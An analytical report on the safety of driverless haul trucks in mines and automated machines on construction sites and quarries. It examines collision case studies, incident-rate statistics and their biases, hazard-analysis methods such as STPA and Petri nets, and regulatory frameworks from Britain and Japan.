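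Wilpinjong now requires at least two slots between a staffed machine and an active dozer. The push area had 30 slots along about 300 metres, so two slots span about 20 metres if all are equally wide. The new tracking system raises an alert when a dozer comes within 25 metres of the excavator's centre and stops the dozer at 20 metres. A dozer reversing at 5 km/h covers those 5 metres in under 4 seconds, so the automatic stop provides most of the protection.

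The mine can override the stop for 30 seconds to recover a dozer, which could travel about 42 metres in that time at 5 km/h. A limit on distance would be safer than a limit on time alone. A fixed 20-metre boundary would be impractical for loading because every truck has to cross it. Trucks can wait farther away, but their final approach still needs another form of protection.

Everyone who enters Wilpinjong's dozer zone now has to carry a portable device that stops all the semi-autonomous dozers within 400 metres. The zone was about 300 by 135 metres at the time of the collision, so a device anywhere inside it would have reached every dozer there. Caterpillar also offers stop devices for everyone who enters the autonomous operating zone of its haul trucks.

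These devices replace the horn that warned the driver in Queensland, and a signal sent directly to the machines avoids a busy voice channel. Someone must still notice the danger. The devices also have to work during a network outage, so the stop signal should not depend on the radio network that carries the truck's normal commands. Once someone presses the button, the machines should stay stopped until a person deliberately releases them. Otherwise, they could restart when the connection returns and recreate the original danger.

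### How the four views treat the loading area

Supporters of separation would keep everyone except the excavator operator out of the area while a truck is reversing. The clean-up dozer would work only on a closed side, and the truck would wait whenever anyone was on foot nearby. These rules would have prevented the Goonyella collision if the control system had been able to detect that the operator was on the ground. But they depend on people reporting when they leave their cabs, unless a seat sensor or personal tag detects it automatically.

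Supporters of onboard detection don't want safety to depend on that report. They would give the truck short-range sensors that can detect a person behind it, whatever the control system has recorded. This seems necessary because people will sometimes get out without telling anyone. But on the evidence from 2023, a mine should not yet make rear detection its main protection. Christmas Creek also shows that detecting an obstacle doesn't help if the system can still release the truck.

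Functional safety specialists would concentrate on that release and treat the permission to reverse, the parking brake and the remote stop as safety functions, each with a required performance level. Reversing takes up little of a truck's time, but the exposure can still be significant. If a truck spends 10 per cent of its time in loading areas and a fifth of that in reverse, always towards a staffed excavator, exposure is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1, or 2 per cent, about the same as in the earlier haul road example. People have more chance to avoid harm because the truck moves slowly, but it can still crush someone.

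Human-factors researchers would ask why the operators thought it was safe to be where they were. At Wilpinjong, the excavator operator was wrong about where the dozers were, and neither the conversation nor the equipment corrected the mistake. At Goonyella, the operator may have assumed that the truck would stay stopped. A display in the excavator could show whether each truck is waiting, released or shut down, and crews could state each machine's exact position when they plan the work. The analysis would also have to cover people who approach stopped trucks on foot.

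These approaches can work together, but people still disagree about automatic restarts. A mine may want trucks to resume by themselves after a brief network interruption, because confirming dozens of restarts could delay production. That is reasonable on an empty haul road, where the truck can check the road ahead. The case for requiring a new command from the operator is much stronger beside a staffed excavator.

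They also disagree about whether electronic controls can replace physical barriers. The NSW Resources Regulator reports that Wilpinjong no longer needs windrows inside the dozer zone because of its new systems. The mine made the change because frequent dozer movements made the windrow unreliable. But in the same report, the regulator tells mines to question procedural controls that replace hard barriers or engineering controls. Electronic tracking can also fail, and the excavator's tracking unit was broken on the day of the collision. If a mine removes the windrow, it should at least make every dozer stop when the excavator's position signal is lost.

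## What the accident and near-miss data show

The collisions at Christmas Creek, Wilpinjong and Goonyella show how driverless machines can crash, but not how often they do. Staffed trucks also crash, and they kill people every year. To find out whether driverless haulage reduces harm, we need to compare its number of incidents per hour worked with the rate for a fair alternative.

Haight and Burgess-Limerick collected the four best-known sets of figures:

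| Source of the figures | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| BHP's Jimblebar mine | The same mine while it changed to driverless trucks, 2014 to 2018 financial years | From 590 to 51 incidents per million truck hours |
| BHP | Jimblebar and BHP's mines with staffed trucks | 75% fewer collisions at Jimblebar |
| Rio Tinto | Its sites with and without driverless trucks | 0.27 against 2.76 collision near misses per million truck hours |
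| Western Australia's regulator | None | 61 incidents, January 2010 to May 2021 |

All three comparisons favour driverless trucks, which are probably safer overall, but the figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem.

### Jimblebar's two answers

The fall from 590 to 51 is about 91 per cent. The figures come from Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), who went through the mine's incident database for *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*. They found 998 haul truck incidents, 566 involving staffed trucks and 432 involving driverless ones.

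Their paper also compares the two kinds of truck directly. Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours, only about 11 per cent fewer than the 968 for staffed trucks.

The mine's yearly rates were 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51, but the paper gives an average of 921 for the whole period. An average cannot be higher than every yearly figure that goes into it, so the two calculations must use different hours or counts. Without the hours for each year, a reader can't tell which is right. Until that is clear, the 91 per cent fall can't be reliably attributed to automation.

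Even if 51 is correct, other things changed besides automation. The mine opened in 2013, so some of the early incidents probably came from new crews on new roads. The driverless system also improved. At first, a truck that reached a 20 km/h zone braked at once from 60 km/h, and the trucks could not predict the paths of other vehicles until after the water cart collision of 2014. The good record also covers only one year. Jimblebar went fully driverless only in November 2017, according to Mining Technology's *Two autonomous trucks collide in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar hub*. Mining Magazine's *BHP's Jimblebar briefly suspended* reports that a "string of low-level safety incidents" stopped production for several hours some time after that 2019 collision.

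The comparison also depends on what counts as an incident. Three quarters of the driverless incidents were lane breaches (190) or detections of a possible collision with another machine (135). A driverless truck records such events automatically, whereas a driver who drifts half a metre out of lane and steers back usually leaves no record. Excluding both types lowers the driverless rate to about 215 per million hours, 78 per cent below the staffed rate. That figure overstates the improvement, because some of the lane breaches were serious slides and some of the detections were real near misses. The improvement could be between 11 and 78 per cent, depending on which of these events a staffed mine would have recorded.

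Another bias makes driverless trucks look safer. Pascoe and colleagues first searched the database for health and safety incidents and missed many of those involving driverless trucks, because staff had filed them under "financial" impact. When a truck with nobody in the cab goes through a windrow, staff may record it only as a repair cost. A mine that counts only incidents filed under safety could report a large improvement even if its trucks left the road as often as before.

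The types of incident are more informative than the total. The paper's overall rates imply about 585,000 hours for staffed trucks and 499,000 for driverless ones. The table divides some of the paper's counts by these hours.

| Incidents per million truck hours | Staffed | Driverless |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to truck drivers or technicians | 233 | 6 |
| Encounters with other haulage vehicles | 133 | 58 |
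| Encounters with light vehicles | 26 | 10 |
| Wet, slippery or rough roads | 55 | 233 |
| Encounters with clean-up machines | 5 | 132 |

The drop in injuries is the best evidence in the study. Many of the drivers had hurt their backs, shoulders or necks, for example when an excavator dropped a heavy load into the tray. The driverless figure comes from only three injuries. One technician hurt a shoulder lifting a refuelling hose, another was hurt aboard a truck during a test when its retarder suddenly slowed it, and the third put a hand into a spinning lidar that looked still. The paper gives each incident a single type, so it probably counts the water cart driver's minor injuries from 2014 elsewhere. But even a dozen more injuries would leave a large gap between the driverless trucks and those with drivers.

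The rate for clean-up machines is about 26 times as high with driverless trucks, which is worrying because these machines have people in them. Automatic recording must explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, since the switching lanes did surprise dozer operators.

### The companies' comparisons

BHP's 75 per cent figure comes from comparing different mines. Jimblebar was fairly new, and BHP's other mines may have had older roads, more intersections or more contractors. The statement that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote does not include the number of collisions, the hours or a definition of a collision.

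BHP's chief technical officer, Laura Tyler, reports in AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities* that vehicle near misses with the potential to kill fell by 90 per cent at the company's Jimblebar and Newman mines after it introduced driverless trucks. But safety was improving across BHP's iron ore mines. The company told investors that events with fatal potential fell by 65 per cent across its Western Australian division between the 2018 and 2022 financial years, and it attributed only part of that fall to automation. A fair test would compare the change at the driverless mines with the change at staffed ones over the same years. If near misses fell by 90 per cent at the driverless mines and by 50 per cent at the staffed ones, for example, then out of every 100 near misses, 50 would have remained without automation and 10 with it, so the reduction due to automation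 would be 80 per cent.

The tenfold difference in Rio Tinto's figures is unlikely to be due to chance. If the rate of 0.27 per million hours came from three near misses in 11 million hours, the true rate could be as high as 0.8, still less than a third of the staffed rate. A bigger problem is that the comparison is partly between Australia and other countries, because about half of Rio Tinto's surface sites use driverless trucks and most of those are in Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that the sites may differ in ways other than automation.

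The companies also count very different events, so their rates can't be meaningfully compared. Jimblebar's 135 detections of a possible collision work out at about 270 per million hours, a thousand times Rio Tinto's rate of near misses. The two companies' trucks can't differ that much in safety, so Rio Tinto must count only much more serious events.

All these measures are used in place of deaths because one company has too few deaths to compare. The substitution works only if a near miss with a driverless truck is about as likely to have killed someone as one with a staffed truck. If near misses fall to a tenth but each remaining one is three times as dangerous, deaths fall only to about a third. The danger of each near miss could rise or fall. Two driverless trucks that nearly collide put nobody in their cabs at risk, but a truck that drives off while a fitter is climbing aboard could easily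 kill the fitter, and a count of vehicle near misses might leave that event out.

### The Western Australian database

The regulator's database doesn't support a comparison, but it is the best public record of how things go wrong. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 53 incidents with driverless trucks and eight with driverless drill rigs:

| Incident | Number |
|---|---|
| Staffed vehicle entered a truck's permission line | 18, including 7 collisions |
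| Truck lost traction | 10 |
| Truck had a mechanical or electrical failure | 10 |
| Other truck incidents | 15 |
| Drill rig hit or nearly hit another rig | 3 |
| Drill rig hit a windrow or trough | 2 |
| Drill rig hit a parked light vehicle | 1 |
| Smoke or fire on a drill rig | 2 |

A person was driving in three of the other truck incidents. One worker moved a truck a short distance and parked it, and it rolled into a light vehicle. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that people at driverless mines may be losing their manual driving skills, which is plausible but hard to show from one case.

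The database gives no truck hours, so nobody can calculate an incident rate from it. It also contains only a small share of incidents. Jimblebar alone recorded 432 driverless truck incidents in five financial years, about eight times as many as the database has for the whole state in more than 11 years.

American records add almost nothing to the evidence. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 injury and near-miss reports from 2010 to 2020 and found 76 that mentioned automation, including one about an automatic welding mask. None involved automated mining equipment.

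### What staffed trucks do

Ordinary haulage is dangerous, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal haul truck incidents in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. According to NIOSH, haul trucks were involved in six of 28 US mining deaths in 2017 and six of 27 in 2018.

Drivers often die in their own cabs. In August 2018, a driver in Western Australia lost control of a fully loaded truck on a long ramp and crashed into a windrow (WorkSafe WA, *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 267*). In July 2026, an American driver died when two haul trucks collided, the country's 16th mining death of the year according to *July 6, 2026 Fatality* (2026), an alert from MSHA, the federal mine safety regulator. Three months later, a front-end loader struck and killed a haul truck driver at a sand mine in Louisiana (gHale, *Contractor Dies after LA Mine Incident*,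 2026).

Tired drivers cause many incidents that are less serious. In the first eight months of 2023, the Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate received 25 reports of microsleeps that led to a collision or an unplanned movement of a heavy machine. Four in five of the operators were driving dump trucks. One woke up when the loaded truck hit and climbed the bank in the middle of the road. The inspectorate thinks the real number of fatigue incidents is higher, because it counted only reports that used the word "microsleep" and many episodes do no harm. Another 31 incidents in the same months involved distraction, and about a third of these involved two-way radios.

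A driverless truck has no driver to fall asleep or fiddle with a radio, so automation removes these causes from the truck, but not from the dozer beside it or the control room. The same bulletin describes the collision at Goonyella, but the counts don't give a rate, so that one incident can't be fairly compared with about 20 dump truck microsleeps without knowing how many hours each kind of truck worked.

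### Fewer people in the way

Much of the safety benefit of driverless haulage comes from having no one in the cab. In October 2026, a bulldozer fell 50 metres at a mine in Taltal, in northern Chile, killing its 61-year-old operator (Diario el Día, *Nuevo accidente minero*, 2026). He was the 13th worker to die in Chilean mining that year. A month later, a driverless truck lost communication and went over an edge in the pit at Minera Centinela, in the same region (BioBioChile, *Camión autónomo se desbarranca tras perder comunicación en rajo de Minera Centinela*, 2026). A driver in the cab could have been killed.

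Automation can also prevent harm that isn't caused by driver error. In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck in Western Australia. A tyre exploded and damaged the cab. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that the regulator should have recorded this as a serious incident that automation had avoided.

But removing the driver doesn't make the truck any safer for everyone else. Suppose that six in ten people who die in haul truck accidents are the trucks' own drivers. Removing the drivers would cut deaths by 60 per cent even if the trucks remained as dangerous to other people as before. If the danger to other people, such as water cart and dozer operators, rose by half, total deaths would still fall by 40 per cent. A mine could accurately report a large improvement without noticing that these people were at greater risk. It should therefore publish a separate rate for people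 outside the trucks. Jimblebar's figures for clean-up machines suggest that this rate would be less favourable.

### How much a record without deaths proves

In 2018, Rio Tinto said that its driverless trucks had moved more than a billion tonnes with "zero injuries attributed to autonomous haul trucks since deployment". Such records are encouraging, but they are evidence about the risk of deaths only if the trucks have operated for enough hours.

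Judging a record without deaths requires a fatal incident rate for staffed trucks. The five fatal incidents in Western Australia give a rough estimate. If the state had an average of 800 haul trucks in those 13 years and each ran 6,000 hours a year, there was one fatal incident every 12.5 million hours. The fleet size is an assumption, and halving it would double the rate.

By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need 37.5 million hours without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than 0.08 per million hours.

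| Aim | Hours needed without a death | Time for a mine with 50 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than staffed trucks | 37.5 million | 125 years |
| Twice as safe | 75 million | 250 years |
| Ten times as safe | 375 million | 1,250 years |

One death would raise the first figure to about 59 million hours. No single mine can ever prove the point this way. The driverless trucks that GlobalData counted worldwide in July 2026 could do it in just over a year if each truck worked 6,000 hours a year without a driver and someone recorded every death.

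Differences in injury rates show up much sooner than differences in death rates because injuries are more common. Caterpillar's record of 145 million kilometres without a lost-time injury is about 5.8 million hours if the trucks averaged 25 km/h. Zero deaths in that many hours would be compatible with a death rate more than six times that of staffed trucks. But staffed trucks at Jimblebar had 233 driver injuries per million hours. If even one in 100 of those had made someone miss a shift, staffed trucks would have caused about 13 lost-time injuries in the same number of hours. Caterpillar's record is therefore good evidence of fewer injuries, provided that it counted everyone the trucks could have hurt, including contractors and people in other vehicles.

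### The dispute at Escondida

In July 2025, BHP announced that it had finished introducing 33 driverless trucks and eight driverless drills at Escondida Norte, part of the world's largest copper mine, in Chile. Within weeks, a workers' union said the trucks were "revealing a huge risk to the safety of workers". According to Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025), the union cited a driverless truck that hit a shovel on 25 August and another that overturned the week before. The union reported no injuries. Its president, Patricio Tapia, said people still worked in the area, for example to maintain the roads.

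BHP replied that it had trained more than 4,800 workers and had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. It said one of the accidents had actually happened in March, and that nobody had been exposed in the shovel collision, which it was still investigating.

The accidents don't show that driverless trucks are more dangerous than staffed ones. If all 33 trucks were working from March to August, they ran about 100,000 hours, and two accidents would be consistent with a rate of about 2 to 73 accidents per million hours. The union also had a reason to choose examples that made BHP look bad, since it often criticises the company and has gone on strike during contract negotiations.

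Still, Tapia's point about the road crews is a good one, and BHP's answer doesn't address it. It is also unclear how a truck could hit a shovel without exposing anyone, since a shovel normally has an operator. The operator may have been away, or BHP may regard someone in a shovel's cab as protected. The investigation report would settle this if BHP published it.

Measuring exposure only while material is moving also misses deaths during maintenance. In September 2026, a heavy structure crushed and killed a mechanical engineer who was replacing a windscreen at Escondida, according to Cooperativa's *Antofagasta* (2026). Nothing in that account connects the death with a driverless truck, but driverless trucks need maintenance too.

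### Has a driverless haul truck killed anyone?

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no confirmed public report of a driverless haul truck killing or seriously injuring anyone in Australia, Chile or North America, but this doesn't establish that there have been no deaths worldwide.

China has about two thirds of the driverless trucks and is the largest gap in the data. There is little sign that detailed incident reports from there have become available since 2023. According to Nordqvist, CiDi alone has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. At 6,000 hours a year each, they would run about 10 million hours in total, more than all the driverless trucks in Australia. A few deaths in China, or a well-documented record without any, could change the overall findings on safety.

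News reports from countries with more open regulators also leave out important details. On 24 July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one worker and leaving another with life-threatening injuries. Less than two weeks later, a truck hit and killed a 59-year-old worker at a mine in the Hunter Valley in New South Wales. Neither Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) nor NBN News' *Investigation into death of Hunter mine worker* (2026) mentions whether the truck had a driver. Both trucks probably did, since most haul trucks still do, but a count of driverless deaths based on news reports would involve guesswork.

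Even with full details, people can disagree about which incidents to count. At Rio Tinto's Brockman 4 mine, an electrician was working on a stationary driverless truck when it moved and crushed a light vehicle parked beside it. Nobody was hurt, and AMSJ's *Haul truck runs over light vehicle* reports that the autonomous system was not thought to have caused the movement. If someone had been killed in the light vehicle, a company could have said truthfully that no death was attributable to automation. A public count should include every death or injury involving a truck that can drive itself, and record separately which mode the truck was in and what made it move.

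## Does experience from mines apply to construction sites?

Nearly all the public evidence on driverless haulage comes from mines, but manufacturers now offer the technology to quarries and earthmoving contractors. The more closely a site resembles a mine, the better the evidence applies to it.

A construction site lasts only as long as the job. If a contractor needs three months to set up the radio network, survey the ground, train everyone and test the machines, that is 1 per cent of the life of a 25-year mine but a sixth of an 18-month road job. The crew also has less time to learn from its mistakes. In Jimblebar's yearly figures, the incident rate dropped sharply only in the fifth year, and many road jobs would be over by then.

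The ground is also less predictable on a construction site than in a mine. Japanese construction machinery researchers Moteki, Yamaguchi and Yuta (2023) point out in *建設機械施工における安全確保に関する一考察* that conditions differ between sites and change daily, so safety has to depend on operators and workers. A mine's pit also changes daily, but the mine's main roads last for years and one company decides who may alter them.

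Several subcontractors may be altering a construction site at once. The *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, written by the British transport research company TRL for the road operator National Highways, gives the example of a new structure that the automated control system does not account for because nobody coordinated the subcontractors' work. It also lists buried pipes and cables, which a machine must either detect or have on its map.

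Many of the people on a construction site are on foot, and the public may be just beyond the fence. The fleet is also smaller and more mixed than a mine's. A hired excavator may be on site for less than a week and never carry a site awareness system.

### Why the methods apply better than the accident rates

Experience from mines applies best to large earthmoving jobs, such as building a dam or a long cutting. The contractor can fence off the land, the machines repeat the same trips for months, and few people need to walk among them. Taking the driver out of the cab brings the same benefit as in a mine. Brakes and emergency stops also work the same way, although they may need a higher performance level on a busy site.

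An exclusion zone like those used in mines would cover most of a housing site and keep out the people building the houses. The contractor could run the machines at night or fence off one area at a time, but either would lose much of the saving expected from automation.

The mines' accident rates are harder to apply to construction sites than their methods. In the earlier example, a detector that missed one encounter in 1,000 produced about 3.7 misses a year across 50 mine trucks. Suppose five driverless machines on a building site each meet someone 40 times a day, 250 days a year. The same detector would then miss someone 50 times a year, although the site has only a tenth as many machines.

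Tonnage hauled is a particularly poor guide to how experience from mines applies to construction sites. A 30-tonne hauler needs eight trips to move what a 240-tonne truck carries in one, so if the sites are otherwise alike, it drives past people eight times as often.

Quarries share some features with mines and others with construction sites. As at a mine, one company usually controls the land for decades, and the route from the rock face to the crusher changes slowly. But the fleets and trucks are smaller than at a mine, and customers' lorries come in from the public road to collect stone. A quarry can often keep those lorries in a sales yard away from the haul road and run a mine-style zone on the rest of the site, whereas a road builder may have public traffic running through the site.

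### Eight haulers and a staffed loader

The SUCCESS project studied a quarry of this kind between December 2018 and October 2020. Its partners were Mälardalen University in Sweden, Volvo Construction Equipment and the assessment company Safety Integrity. The University of York's *Safety assurance of cooperating construction equipment in semi-automated sites (SUCCESS)* reports that the partners were concerned that safety standards dealt with one machine at a time and might not cover dangers that arise when several work together.

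At Volvo's Electric Site, eight battery-powered driverless haulers carried rock from a movable crusher to a fixed one. One person drove the excavator that fed the movable crusher, and another drove the wheel loader that filled the haulers. The loader operator could call for a hauler on a screen in the cab and set the point where it should stop. The haulers otherwise followed predefined routes and waited at decision points for their next task, called a mission.

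The SUCCESS Project Team (2020) tried three methods of finding hazards, namely STPA, HAZOP and fault tree analysis. STPA is used to find unsafe commands. In HAZOP, a group applies guide words such as "late", "reverse" and "omission" to things like a machine's position or speed. Fault tree analysis starts from an outcome such as an injury and works back to its possible causes. The team also turned Volvo's training simulators into a digital twin, a simulated copy of the site on which it could try out mistakes.

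In the first simulated run, two haulers received correct missions and completed them. In the second, one hauler's mission contained a wrong path. The hauler took an unplanned route and finished late without hitting anything, but on a real site it might have met people who did not expect it there. In the third run, a different wrong path led one hauler to meet the other head-on in a fast section, and they collided even though both had collision avoidance.

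Analysing either hauler alone would probably not reveal this hazard. Suppose each hauler detects obstacles 60 metres ahead, travels at 50 km/h, takes half a second to react and brakes at 2 m/s². It stops in about 55 metres, so it passes a test against a parked truck. Two haulers driving towards each other need about 110 metres to stop. If they detect each other at 60 metres, both will still be travelling at about 36 km/h when they collide, even though neither has a fault and each is following its mission.

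To prevent this, the fleet software should not send two machines in opposite directions along the same narrow road. Permission lines enforce this rule in mines. The simulation is better evidence that the hazard exists than of how severe it is, because the project's table of paths gives speeds of up to 50 metres per second (180 km/h), presumably an error for 50 km/h.

### The change of control that STPA missed

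The team also examined what happens when a person takes over a hauler by remote control, for example to move it to the workshop. Its first STPA session on a simplified version of this handover found 15 unsafe commands. One was an unrequested message that released a hauler from the fleet system, which could leave the hauler moving with nothing controlling it.

The session missed a timing problem that can arise when the person with the remote control hands the hauler back by mistake and immediately asks for it again. The fleet system may already have told the hauler to switch to automatic. If the messages are slow, the hauler can receive conflicting instructions and end up in the wrong state. The person may then walk towards the hauler, believing they are in control, when it is about to drive off.

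The team found this with a Petri net, a diagram in which markers move between states as events occur. It drew one net each for the hauler, the remote control and the fleet system, joined them and ran the combined net with different delays. In one run, the hauler's net had markers in both the automatic and remote states. A real hauler could not be in both at once, but this result led the team to the conflicting messages.

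The paper attributes the omission to STPA's focus on one command at a time. This slightly understates the method, which also covers commands that come too late or out of order. The team did check the request for control in this way, but classed a late request as not hazardous in its worksheet. A more suspicious team might have found the problem without a Petri net. But teams do overlook such problems, especially when every message looks harmless by itself, which is a good reason to simulate handovers as well as discuss them.

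Petri nets also have limits. The team modelled its hauler with only two states, far fewer than the real one had, and found it difficult to argue that the combined net was correct. A net of the whole fleet would be much harder to check.

Frequent changes are a bigger difficulty for construction. The SUCCESS Project Team found that adding a machine or changing a route meant reviewing the whole control diagram and every command in it again. If that takes two days and the site changes every day, the analysis will always be out of date. A contractor could instead analyse a range of layouts in advance and allow only changes within that range, such as moving the loading point inside a fenced area.

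### Boundaries that move with the work

The project handled daily change with geofences, virtual boundaries that the haulers must not cross. Some geofences were permanent, while others applied only at certain times or under certain conditions. For instance, if a hauler's obstacle detection failed, the system could draw a capsule-shaped boundary around it to keep other machines farther away. Only one hauler could enter the loading point at a time. The next waited in a queue and then drove in at no more than 20 km/h.

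Geofences suit construction because a supervisor can redraw one much faster than a dozer can move a windrow. They also let people and machines take turns in the same area. If something blocked a path, a hauler could wait while someone drove a new route in another machine, then follow that route, much as the first driverless trucks followed a recorded one.

But a geofence restrains only machines that receive it and have an accurate position. It doesn't stop a labourer from walking into the loading area. The team also proposed that haulers near a machine with a serious fault should drive away from it. That may be sensible if the machine is on fire, but it could be dangerous if people are on their way to help.

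The team then built a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the site was safe enough. The team drew it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to its support, and tied some claims to measurable limits. If simulator data showed that a claim no longer held, the software would update the argument. For example, if the argument assumed that haulers stayed at least 30 metres apart, a recorded gap of 20 metres would trigger an update.

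This is a good way to keep a safety case up to date, but rewriting the argument to match the data does not make the haulers safer. The system should first slow or stop them, and someone should then work out why the gap shrank.

### A proving ground in California

In the 2024 conference paper *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment*, Brosque and Halder apply STPA to a single driverless truck at a proving ground in California. Both work for SafeAI, which converts existing machines to drive themselves. A person drives the loader that fills the truck, and a light vehicle may also enter the zone.

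They first define the truck's operational design domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to work. It may drive only inside a mapped area with defined load and dump zones and haul roads, between 8 am and 5 pm, at up to 15 miles an hour. The ground is loose gravel, without ice, floods or mud. Nobody may be in the truck's path while it is driving itself.

From there, they derive requirements for the software. One unsafe outcome is that the truck does not stop for an obstacle, possibly because the perception system failed to identify it. The software must therefore identify objects when they are between 80 and 40 metres away. The truck must then begin a normal stop when it is 20 metres from an obstacle in one of the zones.

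At 15 mph (24 km/h), a truck with a half-second delay needs about 15 metres to stop on the flat when braking at 2 m/s². On a 10 per cent downhill slope it needs about 26 metres, so the 20-metre rule works only if the zones are fairly level or the truck has already slowed down. Under a separate requirement, the truck must stay at least 20 metres from other equipment in the zones, which it cannot do if it starts braking at 20 metres. It also has to come much closer than that for loading. Having the requirements written down makes such questions easy to raise, which is one of the method's main benefits.

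SafeAI combines STPA with a study of how each component can fail and a list of independent layers of protection, which here are site procedures, a remote stop and the truck's perception. The company also simulated the truck on a map of the site for thousands of hours. Brosque and Halder give no test results or incident counts, so their paper describes how the company looks for hazards but doesn't show how well the truck avoids them.

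The rule that nobody may be in the truck's path is reasonable at a proving ground, where almost everyone works for the same company or follows its procedures. On a construction site, it is the rule most likely to be broken. The contractor would need to show how it keeps people out of the path, or the supplier would need to show that the truck reliably stops for them.

### What British contractors mean by "autonomous"

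A contractor comparing machines first needs to know which parts of the job each one does by itself. TRL divides the work into four stages and gives each stage its own scale:

| Stage | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | 0: a person gathers all the information | 2: the machine gathers it |
| Understand | 0: a person interprets it | 3: the machine interprets, predicts and learns |
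| Decide | 0: a person chooses what to do | 4: the machine chooses, and nobody can override it |
| Act | 0: a person carries it out | 4: the machine carries it out, and nobody can intervene |

A fifth scale covers responsibility and fallback, meaning who takes over when something fails or the machine leaves the conditions it was designed for. One of TRL's examples is a soil compactor at levels 1, 2, 3 and 3. The person and the machine both observe, the machine predicts what will happen and chooses an action that the person can override, and the machine does the work under supervision.

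Separate scales are more useful than the single number that carmakers use. In the framework's example, an airport shuttle on a fixed route and a taxi that can drive anywhere in a city centre may both be level 4, although the taxi's task is far harder. The separate scales also show that a person who receives no information at the early stages cannot take part in the later ones. A contractor should therefore not name someone as the fallback if their screen does not show the ground around the machine.

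The levels do not measure safety, since a fully automatic roller in an empty, fenced area may be much safer than a partly automatic excavator with people around it. The framework therefore also covers the operational design domain, including slopes, soil strength, dust, site access and the other people and vehicles present. An excavator may need separate limits for driving and digging, because it can drive safely across a slope where digging would tip it over.

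National Highways wants such machines to be normal practice by 2035. Workshop participants rated the framework 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.9 for usefulness. These are good scores for a shared vocabulary, but nobody had yet used the framework to decide whether a particular site was safe.

### Japan's three areas

Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism published safety rules for automated construction in 2024. The rules, *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0*, divide a site into three areas. Driverless machines work in an unmanned area, which people normally stay out of. A restricted area surrounds it and must be large enough to contain a machine that behaves unexpectedly. Staffed machines work in the rest of the site. The contractor can leave out the restricted area if a strong barrier or the terrain would stop a runaway machine.

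Whether this layout fits depends heavily on the machine's speed. The table is based on a site 60 metres wide with a restricted strip along both sides. The machine turns towards the edge and then brakes at 2 m/s², either automatically after one second or when a watcher presses a button after five seconds.

| Machine | Strip on each side, automatic stop | Width left to work in | Strip on each side, watcher | Width left to work in |
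|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roller at 5 km/h | 2 m | 56 m | 7 m | 45 m |
| Dump truck at 20 km/h | 13 m | 33 m | 35 m | none |

The site has plenty of room for a slow roller, even if the contractor relies on a person to watch it. The dump truck needs an automatic stop or a solid barrier, and at 40 km/h the site would have no room for it even with an automatic stop.

Soil still has to enter and leave the site, so the rules allow a relay zone on the boundary where dump trucks with drivers can load and unload. Nobody on foot may enter the zone, and the drivers must stay in their cabs. This is stricter than practice at many mine loading areas and would have helped at Goonyella, where the excavator operator had climbed down. But it depends on drivers following the rules, and a driver with a jammed tailgate will be tempted to get out.

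Every driverless machine must have an emergency stop, and must stop automatically if it loses contact with the system that manages it. It must then stay stopped, even after the connection returns, until someone has confirmed that the surroundings are safe. This last requirement is probably the most valuable rule in the document, because the mines' accident reports describe trucks at Christmas Creek and Goonyella reversing after their connections returned.

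The rules are weaker on detecting people. They say contractors should preferably consider whether a machine needs sensors for people and obstacles, but don't require them to fit any. That is defensible inside an area nobody can enter, but much less so beside a relay zone or where cones mark the boundary.

A contractor may move the areas as the work advances, but must first tell everyone concerned where and when. On a site with 200 people, a notice that reaches 98 per cent of them leaves four who think the old boundary still applies. MLIT also requires a new risk assessment when the plan changes or a new hazard appears. It recommends monitoring the boundary, for example with cameras and satellite positioning, which would help to detect people who cross it by mistake before a machine reaches them.

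### Sites at work in 2025 and 2026

In Japan, the ministry initially planned to start with unmanned areas at places such as mountain sites, where the public cannot enter, and move to more complicated sites later. It gave the example of Naruse Dam, where the contractor Kajima was building the embankment with automated machines. The ministry then chose four projects, including Naruse, to check that contractors were putting the rules into practice, and planned a second version of the rules based on the results. Such a check can find unclear or impractical rules, but it cannot establish how many injuries the rules prevent.

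Before the rules existed, each contractor had to explain its safety measures to the local labour inspectors and get their agreement. A ministry summary describes three such explanations. All three covered an unmanned area and a wireless emergency stop. Two listed watchers, a way to keep machines inside the area and a stop on loss of communication, but only one listed a stop on loss of positioning. A machine needs its position to stay behind a virtual boundary, so the other two explanations left out an important safeguard, though the machines may have had it.

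According to the ministry's review of 2025, the number of automated projects doubled that year, the technology spread from dams to other types of work, and regional builders began to use it. The ministry's roadmap still has large earthworks other than dams at the trial stage for the next five years or so. This caution seems right, because a dam in a mountain valley is about as similar to a mine as a construction site can be, and success there is little evidence of how the technology would perform on a road through a town.

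In Europe and North America, quarries are ahead of construction sites in driverless haulage. *Full Self Hauling* (Borrás, 2026) reports that Volvo Autonomous Solutions had moved three million tonnes by September 2026. At 30 tonnes a load, that would be about 100,000 trips. Even if nobody was hurt, the rule of three would allow a true rate of up to three injuries per 100,000 trips. The tonnage is therefore good evidence that the trucks can do the work, but much weaker evidence about the safety of people near them.

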